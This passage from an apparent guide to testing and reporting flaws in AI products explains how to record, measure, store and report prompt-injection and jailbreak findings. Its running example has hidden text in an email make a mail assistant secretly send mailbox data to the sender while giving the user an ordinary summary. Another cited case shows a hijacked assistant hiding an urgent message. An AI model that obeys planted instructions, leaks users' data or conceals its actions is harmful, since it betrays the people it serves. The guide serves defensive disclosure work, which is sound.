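Redaction weakens the evidence unless the owner can recover what the tester removed. Microsoft asked testers to include in every Copilot report the conversation ID, which they could get by typing "/id" into the chat. An engineer with access to the logs can use such an ID to find the full exchange. The FLARE-AI form from Longpre and colleagues has an optional session identifier field for the same purpose. Several developers they consulted wanted more than a text box, such as a link that the product generates automatically.

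The tester's entry for the spoiled trial might give the time, the two accounts and the identifier, then state that the marker arrived with about six lines of a payslip showing a name, an employer and a monthly salary. It would not include the actual name or figures. "Some personal data appeared" would be too vague, because the owner needs to know whether that data was a first name or a bank account.

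This only works while the owner still has the logs. Companies may delete them after a fixed period, and a product may not store temporary chats. The tester should therefore copy the identifier during the trial, report quickly and ask the owner to confirm that it has found the exchange. Until then, unless the rules require immediate deletion, it is better to leave the conversation in the product, since deleting it may also delete the owner's copy. The tester should also keep the redacted screenshot in case the owner later claims to have found nothing in its logs.

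### Dangerous technical text

A tester can remove a few lines from a payslip and keep the rest, but if a jailbreak gets a model to give specific help with a biological weapon, the whole answer is harmful. Pasting that answer into a report may send it to a bounty platform, an email archive and everyone with access to the company's ticket system.

The tester should stop at the first response that goes beyond a refusal or textbook generalities. Asking follow-up questions or checking whether the answer is correct would only make it more useful to an attacker, and showing it to a biologist friend would spread it further. Repeating the test strengthens the mail report, but it is a bad idea here because every success produces another version of the dangerous text. The owner can measure the success rate.

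The payload is worth keeping for retests, encrypted and away from shared folders. The tester should also keep the time, the model version and the conversation identifier, but delete the model's answer. The report can describe the answer by general subject, length and whether it seemed to contain specific steps.

A tester might prefer to demonstrate the method on something harmless, such as making a homework chatbot swear. That doesn't show whether the method works on biological questions, because the developer may apply extra filters only to those. Somebody has to try real questions to find out whether the filters work, and companies want to control who does.

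Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) invites accepted applicants through HackerOne and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives them a secret set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced live model with the same filters. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works reliably across many prompts. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are under an internal grading rubric.

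With this arrangement, the tester submits the technique and names the questions it worked on. The grader can confirm a success by running the technique on the same questions inside the company and scoring the results against the rubric. The tester doesn't need to judge the biology, keep the answers or send them to anyone, and other researchers never see them.

Anthropic's ordinary disclosure policy lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. In the biological programme, participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose even a jailbreak it has already fixed, although Anthropic may itself publish what they submit. Schneier's objection to secrecy applies here, because participants give up the threat of publication that might make a slow company act faster.

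There are good reasons to keep the questions and answers secret, because nobody can recall a dangerous text once it is out, and it may harm people who never used the product. The case for permanent secrecy is weaker for a technique that no longer works on Anthropic's model. Other makers' models may still be vulnerable to it, and the ordinary policy encourages researchers to report shared flaws to every affected company. A participant who suspects a shared weakness should ask Anthropic for consent to warn the other companies privately.

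OpenAI makes a similar division. Its public bounty for safety issues excludes jailbreaks, but the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. These campaigns have covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply when one opens.

Someone who finds such a jailbreak outside any programme can still report it. Anthropic asks people who email it about a jailbreak to include enough detail to replicate the problem, which requires the prompt but not the model's answer. A cautious first email would give only the general subject and the conversation identifier, and ask for a secure way to send the prompt.

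### Child sexual abuse material

Longpre and colleagues apply the term "strict liability" to child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, because even possessing or submitting evidence of it may be illegal. Under strict liability, the prosecution doesn't have to prove a guilty intention. The term is slightly imprecise here, since some of these offences require knowledge and some allow defences. But a tester who saves an image as evidence knows what it is, and can't count on good intentions as a defence.

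The UK government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces this to a 1994 amendment that extended the law on indecent photographs to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted there, says it can be unclear which offence applies to an image that is realistic but visibly artificial. A tester who keeps such an image could still be breaking the law, because even obviously artificial images can fall under a separate offence.

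These laws also stopped companies from checking their own safeguards. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce abuse images, or at significant legal risk if they tried. As a result, developers couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

The 2026 Act addresses this by letting ministers make regulations that give authorised people a "technology testing defence" when they test whether a technology can produce abuse images, extreme pornography or certain intimate images made or shared without consent. Ministers may also attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection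 charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as the kind of body the government had in mind.

The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only after ministers have made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. An outside researcher with a bug bounty account and a company's safe harbor does not have this authorisation, and neither does an employee whose manager has approved the test.

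Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section had not come into force by July 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at ordinary developers, but a tester who downloads such a model to study it could fall within the wording. The accused has a defence if they can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

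In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, which it defines to include computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. How far the Constitution allows punishment for wholly synthetic images remains disputed. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. Federal law has traditionally made no exception for safety testing, and a company's permission can't create one. A US company that wants to test for such material needs specialist legal advice before it starts.

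No one else should test for it at all. If an image model produces such material during another test, the tester should stop the whole session. They shouldn't take a screenshot, forward the image, ask a colleague for a second opinion or repeat the prompt to measure a success rate. One occurrence is enough to report, and a repeat could be another offence. An AI agent that tests image models needs a filter that halts it before it saves any such material.

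Reporting forms give testers little help with such evidence. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's had guidance on abuse material, though Google's bug-reporting programme sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. A conscientious tester using one of the other forms could easily commit an offence by attaching an abuse image as evidence.

People filing a report through FLARE-AI first state whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form blocks the submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted had suggested sending detailed evidence to the IWF or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, and submitting a sanitised report through the form. Some also wanted to remove the free-text boxes,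 because a detailed description might itself count as distributing illegal content.

Blocking the report is safer for the reporter, but the developer may then not hear about the failure through the form. The tester can contact the authorities and the developer separately. They should ask NCMEC, the IWF or the police how to proceed before sending any material, since transmitting it may also be an offence. The developer needs only a short notice, sent to its legal team or through its channel for illegal content, with the model, the time, the conversation identifier and a statement that the output appeared to be child sexual abuse material. The notice should contain no image, prompt or description of the scene.

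## Recording exact inputs, outputs and success rates

A tester should write the record during the test and finish it before sending the report, because the company behind a hosted AI product may change the model, delete its logs or repair the flaw at any time. A repair is most likely just after the company reads the report. Once the flaw is repaired, a tester who never noted whether the assistant's memory was on can't run another trial to find out. With ordinary software, they could usually reinstall the same version and check.

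Finishing the record should delay the report by an hour or two at most, because most of it is files the tester saves while testing. If the flaw is already exposing real people's data, the tester should send the owner a two-line warning first and the record later the same day. Otherwise it is better to finish the record before reporting. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic rewards only the first report, and only if its staff can fully reproduce the problem, so an incomplete record sent early may earn nothing.

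### What screenshots and paraphrases leave out

Suppose the mail tester keeps a screenshot of the message from account A and another of the assistant's summary, and writes underneath, "Hidden text in the email made the assistant forward the marker." This record is accurate, but an engineer could do very little with it.

The screenshot of the message shows a friendly note about lunch but not the hidden text, which the tester made invisible to human readers. The screenshot of the summary doesn't show that the assistant also searched the mailbox and sent something. The engineer has to make up hidden text to try. If that wording fails, they may reasonably conclude that the flaw doesn't exist or that a filter already stops it.

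An attack that worked once may fail the next time, even with the exact wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models through text planted in mail, web pages and code. When the organisers later reran some of the successful attacks on the same models, many no longer worked. An engineer who has only a paraphrase of an attack can't tell whether it failed by chance or because the wording changed.

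Screenshots are still worth taking because they show what a user would have seen. Microsoft accepts a screenshot or video as evidence that the tester triggered a flaw but prefers more detailed output, according to its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. That guidance applies to reports filed with the company's security response centre before 20 October 2026.

### Keeping the exact input

The tester should save the payload as a file, in the form the system received. For the mail attack, this is the message source, which includes the formatting code, hidden text and technical headers. Most mail programs can display or save it. It's best to save both the copy sent from account A and the copy received in account B, because mail servers sometimes rewrite formatting on the way.

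Copying text from one program to another can change it in ways a reader is unlikely to notice. Word processors replace straight quotation marks with curly ones. Other programs remove characters with no width on the screen, or merge double spaces. A language model processes text as a series of short chunks called tokens, and one altered space can change the series.

The record should include attachments as original files, because opening a PDF and saving it again may drop a hidden layer. It should also include earlier turns of the conversation. If B's user had asked the assistant about lunch plans two minutes before asking for the summary, the model would have read that exchange along with the hidden text. The other messages in B's mailbox are also part of the input, and the mail tester can save all of them because they are invented.

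Some recipients want a shorter payload than the one the tester first used. Microsoft reserves its medium and high quality grades for reports with a reliable, minimised proof of concept, meaning one that contains nothing redundant. In a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, it offered $5,000 for a medium-quality report of a critical information-disclosure flaw and $2,000 for a low-quality one.

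A tester can often work out which lines of an ordinary software exploit do nothing, but it is much harder to tell which sentences of a prompt a language model would ignore. Every shortened version of the prompt is a new attack that needs its own trials. The tester should therefore keep the original, cut only what is plainly irrelevant, and never report one version's success rate as another's.

### Saving the output and the tool calls

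The record should include the full text of the assistant's reply and its tool calls, which are requests the model sends to other software, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. The reply can look normal even when the tool calls are not. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one example, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent mail, and the hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. A tester who saved only that summary would wrongly record the attack as a failure.

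Many products show their tool calls in an activity panel, and the tester should save all of it. If there is no panel, the tester can record the effects of the calls. In the mail test, these are the message in B's Sent folder and the technical headers of the message that A received, which include a time and an identifier. An employee may also be able to get the server logs for both accounts, if the permission for the test covers them.

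Before the first trial, the tester should also write down what the system ought to do. Participants in the Microsoft 365 event had to describe the behaviour they expected. For the mail test, it is enough to write that the assistant should summarize the messages and send nothing. Looking up the expected behaviour sometimes prevents a wasted report, because a surprising action may be a documented feature.

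### Time, account and conversation identifier

The tester should record in UTC when each trial started and when the marker arrived, because the owner's servers may be in a different time zone. A tester in Berlin who writes "9:14" in early October means 07:14 UTC. An engineer who searches the logs around 09:14 UTC will find nothing, and may take this as evidence that the trial never happened.

For each account, the record should give its name, its type (free or business, for example) and its role in the attack. Anthropic also wants testers to label their activity so that it can investigate and confirm reports. They must register test accounts with the email address HackerOne gives them, which ends in "@wearehackerone.com". They must also add a header (a line of extra information sent with a web request) to their requests, named "X-HackerOne-Handle" and followed by their HackerOne username.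 Browsers don't add this header unless the tester sets up a tool to do it, so the record should show whether it was in place from the start and when any requests went out without it.

Microsoft wants reports on its consumer Copilot to include the conversation identifier under "Steps to reproduce". A tester who starts a new conversation for every trial should save all the identifiers, including those from failed trials. In the Microsoft 365 event, testers also had to flag the conversation inside the product by clicking the thumbs-down button under the reply and entering "MSRC report" and the identifier in the feedback box.

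### Model, access route and settings

If a product doesn't display its model's version, the tester can record whatever model name it does display, and the version number of the app or website. Asking the model doesn't help much, because models frequently get their own version wrong. Microsoft asks in its bounty terms for the version numbers on which the tester confirmed the flaw, and it pays for a Copilot flaw only if the flaw still occurs on the latest version. The tester should therefore install any waiting update before running the trials to be reported.

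Recording "unknown" is better than leaving a field blank, because a blank could mean that the tester forgot to look. Security researchers who tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form complained that it lacked "unknown" options, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form in response to such complaints.

The tester should also record the access route and their own location, because laws differ between countries and a company may configure its product to match. The settings to record include the language, any choice between quick and careful answers, and, for someone using the programming interface, the standing instructions and the amount of randomness in the output. Dziemian and colleagues found that the same attacks worked 35% of the time against a version of Kimi K2 that answers directly and 30% against one that reasons first, so an engineer who tests the wrong mode could measure a different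 success rate from the one reported.

The tester should list every tool that was switched on, because an assistant can leak data by email only if it has a tool for sending email. Memory should have a separate entry, because some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and a note stored in trial 3 changes the assistant's state for trial 4. The simplest approach is to switch memory off and record that.

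A tester with a full record can fill in a short reporting form or a long one, and may need to fill in several if the flaw affects more than one company. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while MITRE ATLAS's had 53.

### Failed attempts

Failed trials belong in the record because the success rate can't be calculated without them. They may also show engineers which safeguard worked. If the assistant ignored the hidden text in four failed trials but in a fifth wrote the message and asked the user to confirm it, the engineers know that a confirmation step exists and that the assistant skipped it in the trials where the attack succeeded.

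The record should also include wordings that never worked, marked as such. Finding a wording that succeeds after two failed attempts tells a tester something different from finding one after two hundred. This matters most when an AI agent does the testing, because an agent can try hundreds of variants and then present the best one. The agent's supervisor should set up the testing software to log every request and reply automatically, because the agent's own summary is a paraphrase, with the same faults as a person's.

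### A sample record

A complete record for the mail test might look like this. The payload entry contains a placeholder for the hidden instruction, and the real text is in a separate file.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | MA-01. Begun 6 October 2026, 07:02 UTC; finished 12:05 UTC, before the report |
| Tester and permission | Name and contact address; maker's public testing policy, copy saved 6 October 2026 |
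| Accounts | A sends the message and receives the marker; B is the victim. Both are free personal accounts belonging to the tester |
| Access route | Website, in Firefox on Windows 11, from Germany |
| Model and version | Model unknown (not displayed); website version 4.18.2 |
| Settings | English; all others at their defaults |
| Tools and memory | Mail search and mail sending on; calendar off; memory off |
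| B's mailbox | Six invented messages, one with the marker MARKER-7Q4X-TEST; saved as mailbox-b.mbox |
| Payload | payload.eml, as received by B. Visible text: a lunch invitation. Hidden text: [PLACEHOLDER: find the marker and mail it to A] |
| User's request | "Summarize this morning's mail", as the first message of a new conversation |
| Expected result | A summary; no mail sent |
| Observed result | An ordinary summary that doesn't mention the marker; a message with the marker in B's Sent folder and in A's inbox |
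| Tool calls | In successful trials, one mail search and one send; activity panel saved as text for all trials |
| Counting rule | Success: the marker reaches A within five minutes. Runs that stop before the assistant reads any mail don't count |
| Result | 20 trials, 07:14 to 11:31 UTC: 15 successes, 5 failures |
| Failures | Trials 4, 7, 13 and 18: summary only. Trial 12: the assistant wrote the message but asked B's user to confirm; user declined |
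| Uncounted runs | One, at 09:20 UTC: service error before the assistant read any mail |
| Comparison | Same message without the hidden text, 3 runs: no mail sent |
| Earlier wordings | Two, tried once each without success; saved as draft-1.eml and draft-2.eml |
| Identifiers | Conversation and message identifiers for every run, in trials.csv |
| Other people's data | None seen |
| File hashes | SHA-256 values for all files, in hashes.txt |
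| Storage | Encrypted folder, tester only. Delete 90 days after the owner confirms the repair, or on 6 October 2027 if that comes first |

The comparison runs rule out the possibility that the assistant forwards such messages anyway, for instance because it tries to be helpful about anything that looks like a code. Three runs are few, but they only need to rule out behavior that would occur most of the time.

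The tester should write down the counting rule before the trials begin. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call an awkward failure a service error and leave it out. The calculations below show that such omissions can matter more than one might expect.

### How many trials are enough

OpenAI sets a 50% threshold for agent hijacks but doesn't specify how many trials the tester should run, or how many its own staff will. According to ITPro, OpenAI also wants issues reported to the programme to be "consistently reproducible". For agent hijacks this presumably means meeting the 50% threshold, since the usual sense of "consistently" would exclude attacks that fail half the time, which the threshold accepts.

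A tester who gets six successes in ten trials, an apparent pass, might have been lucky, because a flaw that works only 40% of the time will produce six or more successes about one time in six.

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have distorted the result. It gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of trials. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95%), its two ends are:

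(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 successes in 10, this comes to (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, so the flaw might work in about 31% to 83% of attempts.

For the mail test's 15 successes in 20 runs, the formula gives (0.846 ± 0.213) ÷ 1.192, which is the 53% to 89% quoted earlier. The lower end is only just above half. With 14 successes it would have been 48%, and if the tester had counted the run with the service error as a failure, making it 15 in 21, it would have been almost exactly 50%.

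Counting the first success can also inflate the success rate. The mail tester tried two wordings that failed and a third that worked, and only then decided to run twenty trials. If trial 1 is the success that prompted the decision, it could not have been a failure, because the tester would then have moved on to a fourth wording. Leaving it out gives 14 in 19, with an interval that starts at 51%. The conclusion still holds, but with only ten trials, leaving out the first success could easily make the conclusion unsupported. It's cleaner to settle on a wording first and then run a fixed number of new trials, all of which count.

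A tester should also fix the number of attempts in advance. One who stops once the success rate looks good will, on average, report too high a rate.

OpenAI doesn't ask for an interval, but one helps predict what its staff will find when they try the attack themselves. If the true rate is 53%, the bottom of the range, they would see fewer than five successes in ten trials about 30% of the time. The tester should therefore report the counts as well as the percentage, so that a recipient who sees four successes in ten trials knows this doesn't contradict the reported rate.

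### When the trials affect one another

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. Tests of live AI products can break these assumptions in several ways.

Earlier trials can affect later ones. If a tester emails a hidden instruction to an assistant in each trial and leaves the old messages in the mailbox, there will be ten copies by trial 10, and the assistant might read all of them while preparing one summary. Memory can also carry information from one trial to the next. Some products store a reply and return it when the same request is repeated, in which case twenty identical results are really one result. An abuse filter may also detect the repeated messages and start blocking the account, which would lower the measured success rate.

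The tester can prevent most of this by deleting the previous message before sending the next, starting a new conversation each time, keeping memory off and leaving some time between trials. The order of the results is also a useful check. In the sample record, the failures are scattered through the series. If the first fifteen trials had succeeded and the last five had failed, the rate would still be 75%, but it would be misleading. With a constant success rate, five failures in twenty trials would all come at the end only once in about 15,500 series. The company would probably have changed something, and the tester should then report the times of the last success and the first failure instead of an average.

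A success rate also applies only to the situation that produced it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates this with tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The attacks covered five harmful tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average when staff tried each attack once. When they tried each one 25 times, the average rose to 80%, apparently counting an attack as successful if any attempt worked. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them would have worked at least once, not just 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked reliably. The mail tester's 75% is a rate for one message, one request and one mailbox, and might be 20% or 100% with a different mailbox.

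### Repeating only the harmless version

All twenty trials should use the marker, because an error that occurs in one trial in twenty will probably show up at least once. With the marker and invented mail, that error does no damage. If the payload asked for the latest payslip or told the assistant to delete old messages, a single mistake about which account was in use could hurt somebody.

The harmless version's success rate may differ from that of a harmful one. CAISI found that success varied widely between tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to emailing out a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attack that emailed out files succeeded less often than most. A model may well refuse to forward bank details after following an instruction to forward a meaningless string.

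The tester should describe the figure as the rate at which a marker moved. The owner's engineers can measure the rate for payslips in a copy of the system that contains no real ones, but they probably don't need that figure before starting a repair.

### Retesting a repair

After the owner announces a fix, somebody should run the saved payload again. An outside tester should first check that their permission to test still applies, since it may have covered only certain dates, and tell the owner how many trials they plan to run.

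The retest should begin by checking that the set-up still works. The tester can confirm that the message reaches B's inbox, that the assistant includes the message's visible text in a summary, and that the assistant can still send mail when B's user asks it to. Without these checks, twenty failed attempts might only mean that a spam filter caught the message or that the company has temporarily turned off mail sending. Either could be a sensible emergency measure, but the flaw would return if the company reversed it.

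Suppose the checks pass and the marker doesn't arrive in any of twenty trials. The repair has clearly had an effect, because an attack that works even 53% of the time would almost never fail twenty times in a row. But the attack may still work sometimes. If it now succeeds at a rate *r*, the chance of twenty failures in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 14%. An attack that still works one time in seven would therefore fail all twenty trials in about one retest out of twenty.

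This calculation gives only an upper limit, which suits a retest because the question is how bad the remaining flaw could be. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 in 20 has a slightly higher upper limit, 16%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a good enough estimate without a calculator, which here is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%.

To rule out a 5% rate at the same level of confidence, the tester needs 59 clean trials, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. Even a 5% rate matters, because sending mail costs an attacker almost nothing. An attacker who sends 25 such messages, each with an independent 5% chance of working, has a 72% chance that at least one will work.

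Fifty-nine trials on a live service may exceed what the rules allow, and 299 almost certainly will. The owner is better placed to run them, using a private copy of the system and software that resets the mailbox between trials. An outside tester can reasonably run twenty, report that the rate is now probably below 14%, and ask the owner what its own tests found.

A partial repair is easier to recognise. If the marker arrives in 2 of 20 trials, the interval is about 3% to 30%, well below the original 53% to 89%, so the repair helped, but the attack still works. A tester who sees one success early in the retest should still run all the planned trials, because the owner will want the new rate.

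Even 299 clean trials would cover only the saved payload. The company might have blocked that exact wording while the assistant still follows other strangers' instructions. In CAISI's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for that model, the best worked 81% of the time. A tester who wants to try a reworded message should treat it as a new attack and ask permission first. Asking the owner what the repair changed may be enough. If the assistant now needs the user's approval before it sends anything, the wording of the hidden text matters far less than if the company has added a phrase to a filter.

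### Storing the record

A finished record contains working instructions for attacking a live product, so as few people as possible should be able to open it. For an outside researcher, this usually means an encrypted folder on one computer. Inside a company, it means a folder that only the tester and the team that owns the product can read, and the ticket contains a link instead of the payload. Bug trackers, team chats and shared drives are often open to hundreds of people who have no part in the repair.

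If the tester saves a payload in a mailbox or document folder that an AI assistant can read, the assistant may follow the hidden text, a further risk that most ordinary exploit code doesn't carry. An engineer could set off the attack by accident by asking an assistant to summarize a ticket that contains the payload. Putting the payload in an encrypted archive prevents this, and the archive's name should warn people not to open the contents with an AI tool.

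A hash lets anyone check that a file hasn't changed. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different result. The tester should compute a hash for each file as soon as the trials end, and again before a retest, to check that an editor or mail program hasn't altered the payload. Hashes can also help in a dispute if the report includes them, because the owner then has a dated copy. A list kept only on the tester's computer proves little, since the tester could have changed the files and computed new hashes.

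Some material should never enter the record, such as the stranger's payslip or the weapons text. A redacted file needs its own hash because it differs from the original. Anthropic's rule against retaining any data collected during a test could be read to cover the tester's own prompts and marker. That can't be what Anthropic intends, because its policy also requires detailed steps that its staff can reproduce. A worried tester can ask at the address in the policy.

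The record should have a deletion date from the start, because people rarely clean up old folders. The date must leave time for the repair, the retest and any publication the tester and owner agree on. In the sample, the tester will delete the record 90 days after the owner confirms the repair, or after a year if no confirmation comes. If the flaw is still open after a year, the tester can extend the date and note the reason. Deletion should include backups and any copy in an AI agent's transcript. The tester can keep a short note of the dates, the success rate and the hashes, none of which would help an attacker.

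## Writing a report that the recipient can act on

A triage engineer is usually the first person to read a vulnerability report. They must decide whether the flaw is real, whether somebody has already reported it, how serious it is and which team should fix it. At first, they know only what the tester wrote about the test.

These decisions determine what a good report includes. A two- or three-sentence summary helps the engineer choose a team and search for earlier reports. With steps to reproduce the flaw and evidence that it occurred, they can trigger it themselves or find it in the logs. An impact statement explains what an attacker gains, which helps them decide how urgent the repair is.

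It can be hard to route a report about an AI product to the right team. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to send reports to separate teams for security, privacy, safety, safeguards and user support. If the mail tester writes only that the assistant leaked data, the report may go to the privacy team, which can't change how the assistant treats incoming messages. It would be better to write that hidden text in a message made the assistant send mailbox data to the message's sender.

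### What GitHub and Anthropic ask for

GitHub asks for a short summary, clear steps with supporting evidence such as screenshots or terminal output, and an impact statement. Anthropic asks for the vulnerability's type, severity and location, a summary, technical details, steps to reproduce it, proof-of-concept material, and any potential impact and recommended fix.

Most of Anthropic's extra items would fit inside GitHub's steps; only the severity rating and the fix are new. Outsiders can't see the code, so they should suggest a fix only if the test points to one. In one of the mail tester's failed trials, the assistant asked the user to confirm before sending, so the tester could usefully suggest requiring that confirmation every time. Suggesting that the model be retrained would be a guess about the cause.

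The companies also differ on length. Anthropic tells researchers that more detail makes an effective response more likely, while GitHub complains that multi-page narratives and restated background bury the finding. The tester can satisfy both by attaching the full test record to a one-page report.

Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report and pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If hidden text in a calendar invitation also worked on the mail assistant, the tester should probably add that finding to the existing report.

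Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI's reports of flaws in other organisations' software typically include an impact summary, the affected versions and, where possible, reproduction steps or a proof of concept. Where feasible, OpenAI also includes a ready-made copy of the software environment in which the flaw occurs. Only the company that runs a hosted mail assistant can supply such a copy, but an outside tester can attach the payload and the invented mailbox.

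### How much a form should ask for

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security coordinators and incident databases, accessing most of them between July 2025 and January 2026. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some answered written questions or watched demonstrations of early FLARE-AI prototypes, while security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier.

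The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. OpenAI's security bounty required four fields, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, required 18 to 20. The number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects, because one field can ask for several things. OpenAI's seven fields covered 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields covered nine.

Most forms had no fields for the model's version, the access route, or whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms covered publication, although recipients called this information critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

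Reporters want short forms, and security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. But recipients want enough detail to act without writing back, and with an AI product, a follow-up question may come too late because the model may have changed.

FLARE-AI requires only six items: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. People who have more to report can fill in up to 30 fields. The form asks at the start whether the flaw has already caused harm. It also asks whether somebody with bad intentions could use the flaw. The mail tester would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and would then see questions about what access an attacker needs. Somebody reporting that a chatbot accidentally gives wrong first-aid advice that has caused no harm so far would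 answer no to both and skip the questions about access.

The team also moved the impact question ahead of the free-text description so that reporters would have the consequences in mind when describing the flaw. The design is sensible, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster triage. Because some fields are optional, a hurried reporter can still leave out information developers want, such as the conversation identifier.

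### Separating results from guesses

An observation is something the tester saw or saved, such as a message containing the marker arriving in account A. A demonstrated result is a conclusion that the observations support. For example, the mail tester can conclude that the hidden text caused the leak because the assistant sent nothing in the comparison runs without that text.

The tester tried only a harmless string, but it's reasonable to infer that the assistant would also send a payslip. The report should include this inference, because it's why the flaw matters, and label it as untested.

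The tester's explanation of the cause is usually an inference too. Academic researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues doubted that people outside a company could tell whether training data or a system prompt caused a flaw. If the tester writes that the model was badly trained, an engineer may waste a day on the model when the fault is a missing permission check in the mail software.

A sample report in the FLARE-AI paper, included only to illustrate the file format, mixes up these categories. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes extracting complete sets of internal values from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An engineer couldn't tell whether the reporter had also attacked GPT-3.5-Turbo or had assumed it shared the weakness.

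### Stating the limits of the test

The report should give the time of the last trial and list what the tester left untested. If it doesn't mention attachments, an engineer may assume that the tester tried them and found no problem. The times and account names also help the owner's security staff tell the test from a real attack. If they find a similar message sent between two other accounts that afternoon, they'll know to investigate it.

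Any accidental access to other people's data belongs at the top of the report, because the owner may have only days to notify a regulator. If the tester saw nobody else's data, one sentence saying so is enough.

Anthropic also asks for any plans to publish. The mail tester could write that they want to publish after the repair and agree on a date with the owner. A tester who has already submitted a conference talk should give its date, since the owner may need to bring the repair forward. Neither tester should tie these plans to payment, because that would make them a threat.

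### Rating severity

Companies rate severity to decide what to fix first and, in a bounty programme, how much to pay. Microsoft extended its existing severity scale to AI in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*.

Microsoft currently rates a prompt injection as "critical" if the attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click once, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft separately lists attacks that only influence the model's output. It treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

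The mail-assistant flaw falls between the top two ratings. B's user never opened the message or clicked a link, but did ask for a summary. The tester could call the flaw critical, since people use a mail assistant to summarize their mail, while the owner could call it important, since nothing happens until the user asks. The tester should describe exactly what the user did, so that the engineer can apply the company's own rule.

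Some of Microsoft's severity ratings depend on how it has classified the data, which the tester can't see. Microsoft rates extracting another user's input as important if the data is classified as confidential, but low if it is general or public. The rating for stealing a model ranges from critical to low in the same way. The tester can only describe the data.

Other findings get no severity rating. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability. To decide whether harmful content is in scope, it considers how deep the model's answer goes and whether the information is already available elsewhere. A tester who marks such a finding "critical" may think the company is dismissing the danger when it has put the finding in a different category.

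Owners and testers may also disagree about who is responsible, as they might under GitHub's rule about content that users choose to give an AI tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an optional mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. A tester who shows malicious code running this way may demonstrate real harm and still earn nothing. The report should therefore state whether the attack works with the default settings.

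FLARE-AI includes separate ratings for individual and societal harm because academics pointed out to Longpre and colleagues that subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal across a society.

Money makes all of these disagreements worse, because the finder earns more from a high rating and the company that sets the rating pays the reward. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. OpenAI would now pay $51,577 for it, including bonuses, up from $6,500.

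Testers can make a severity rating less open to dispute by using the owner's scale, giving one reason for the rating and naming a fact that would change it. The mail tester might write "high, because the user never opened the message; lower if business accounts always ask before sending". An engineer who finds one exaggerated claim will tend to doubt the rest of the report.

### The surge of AI-written reports

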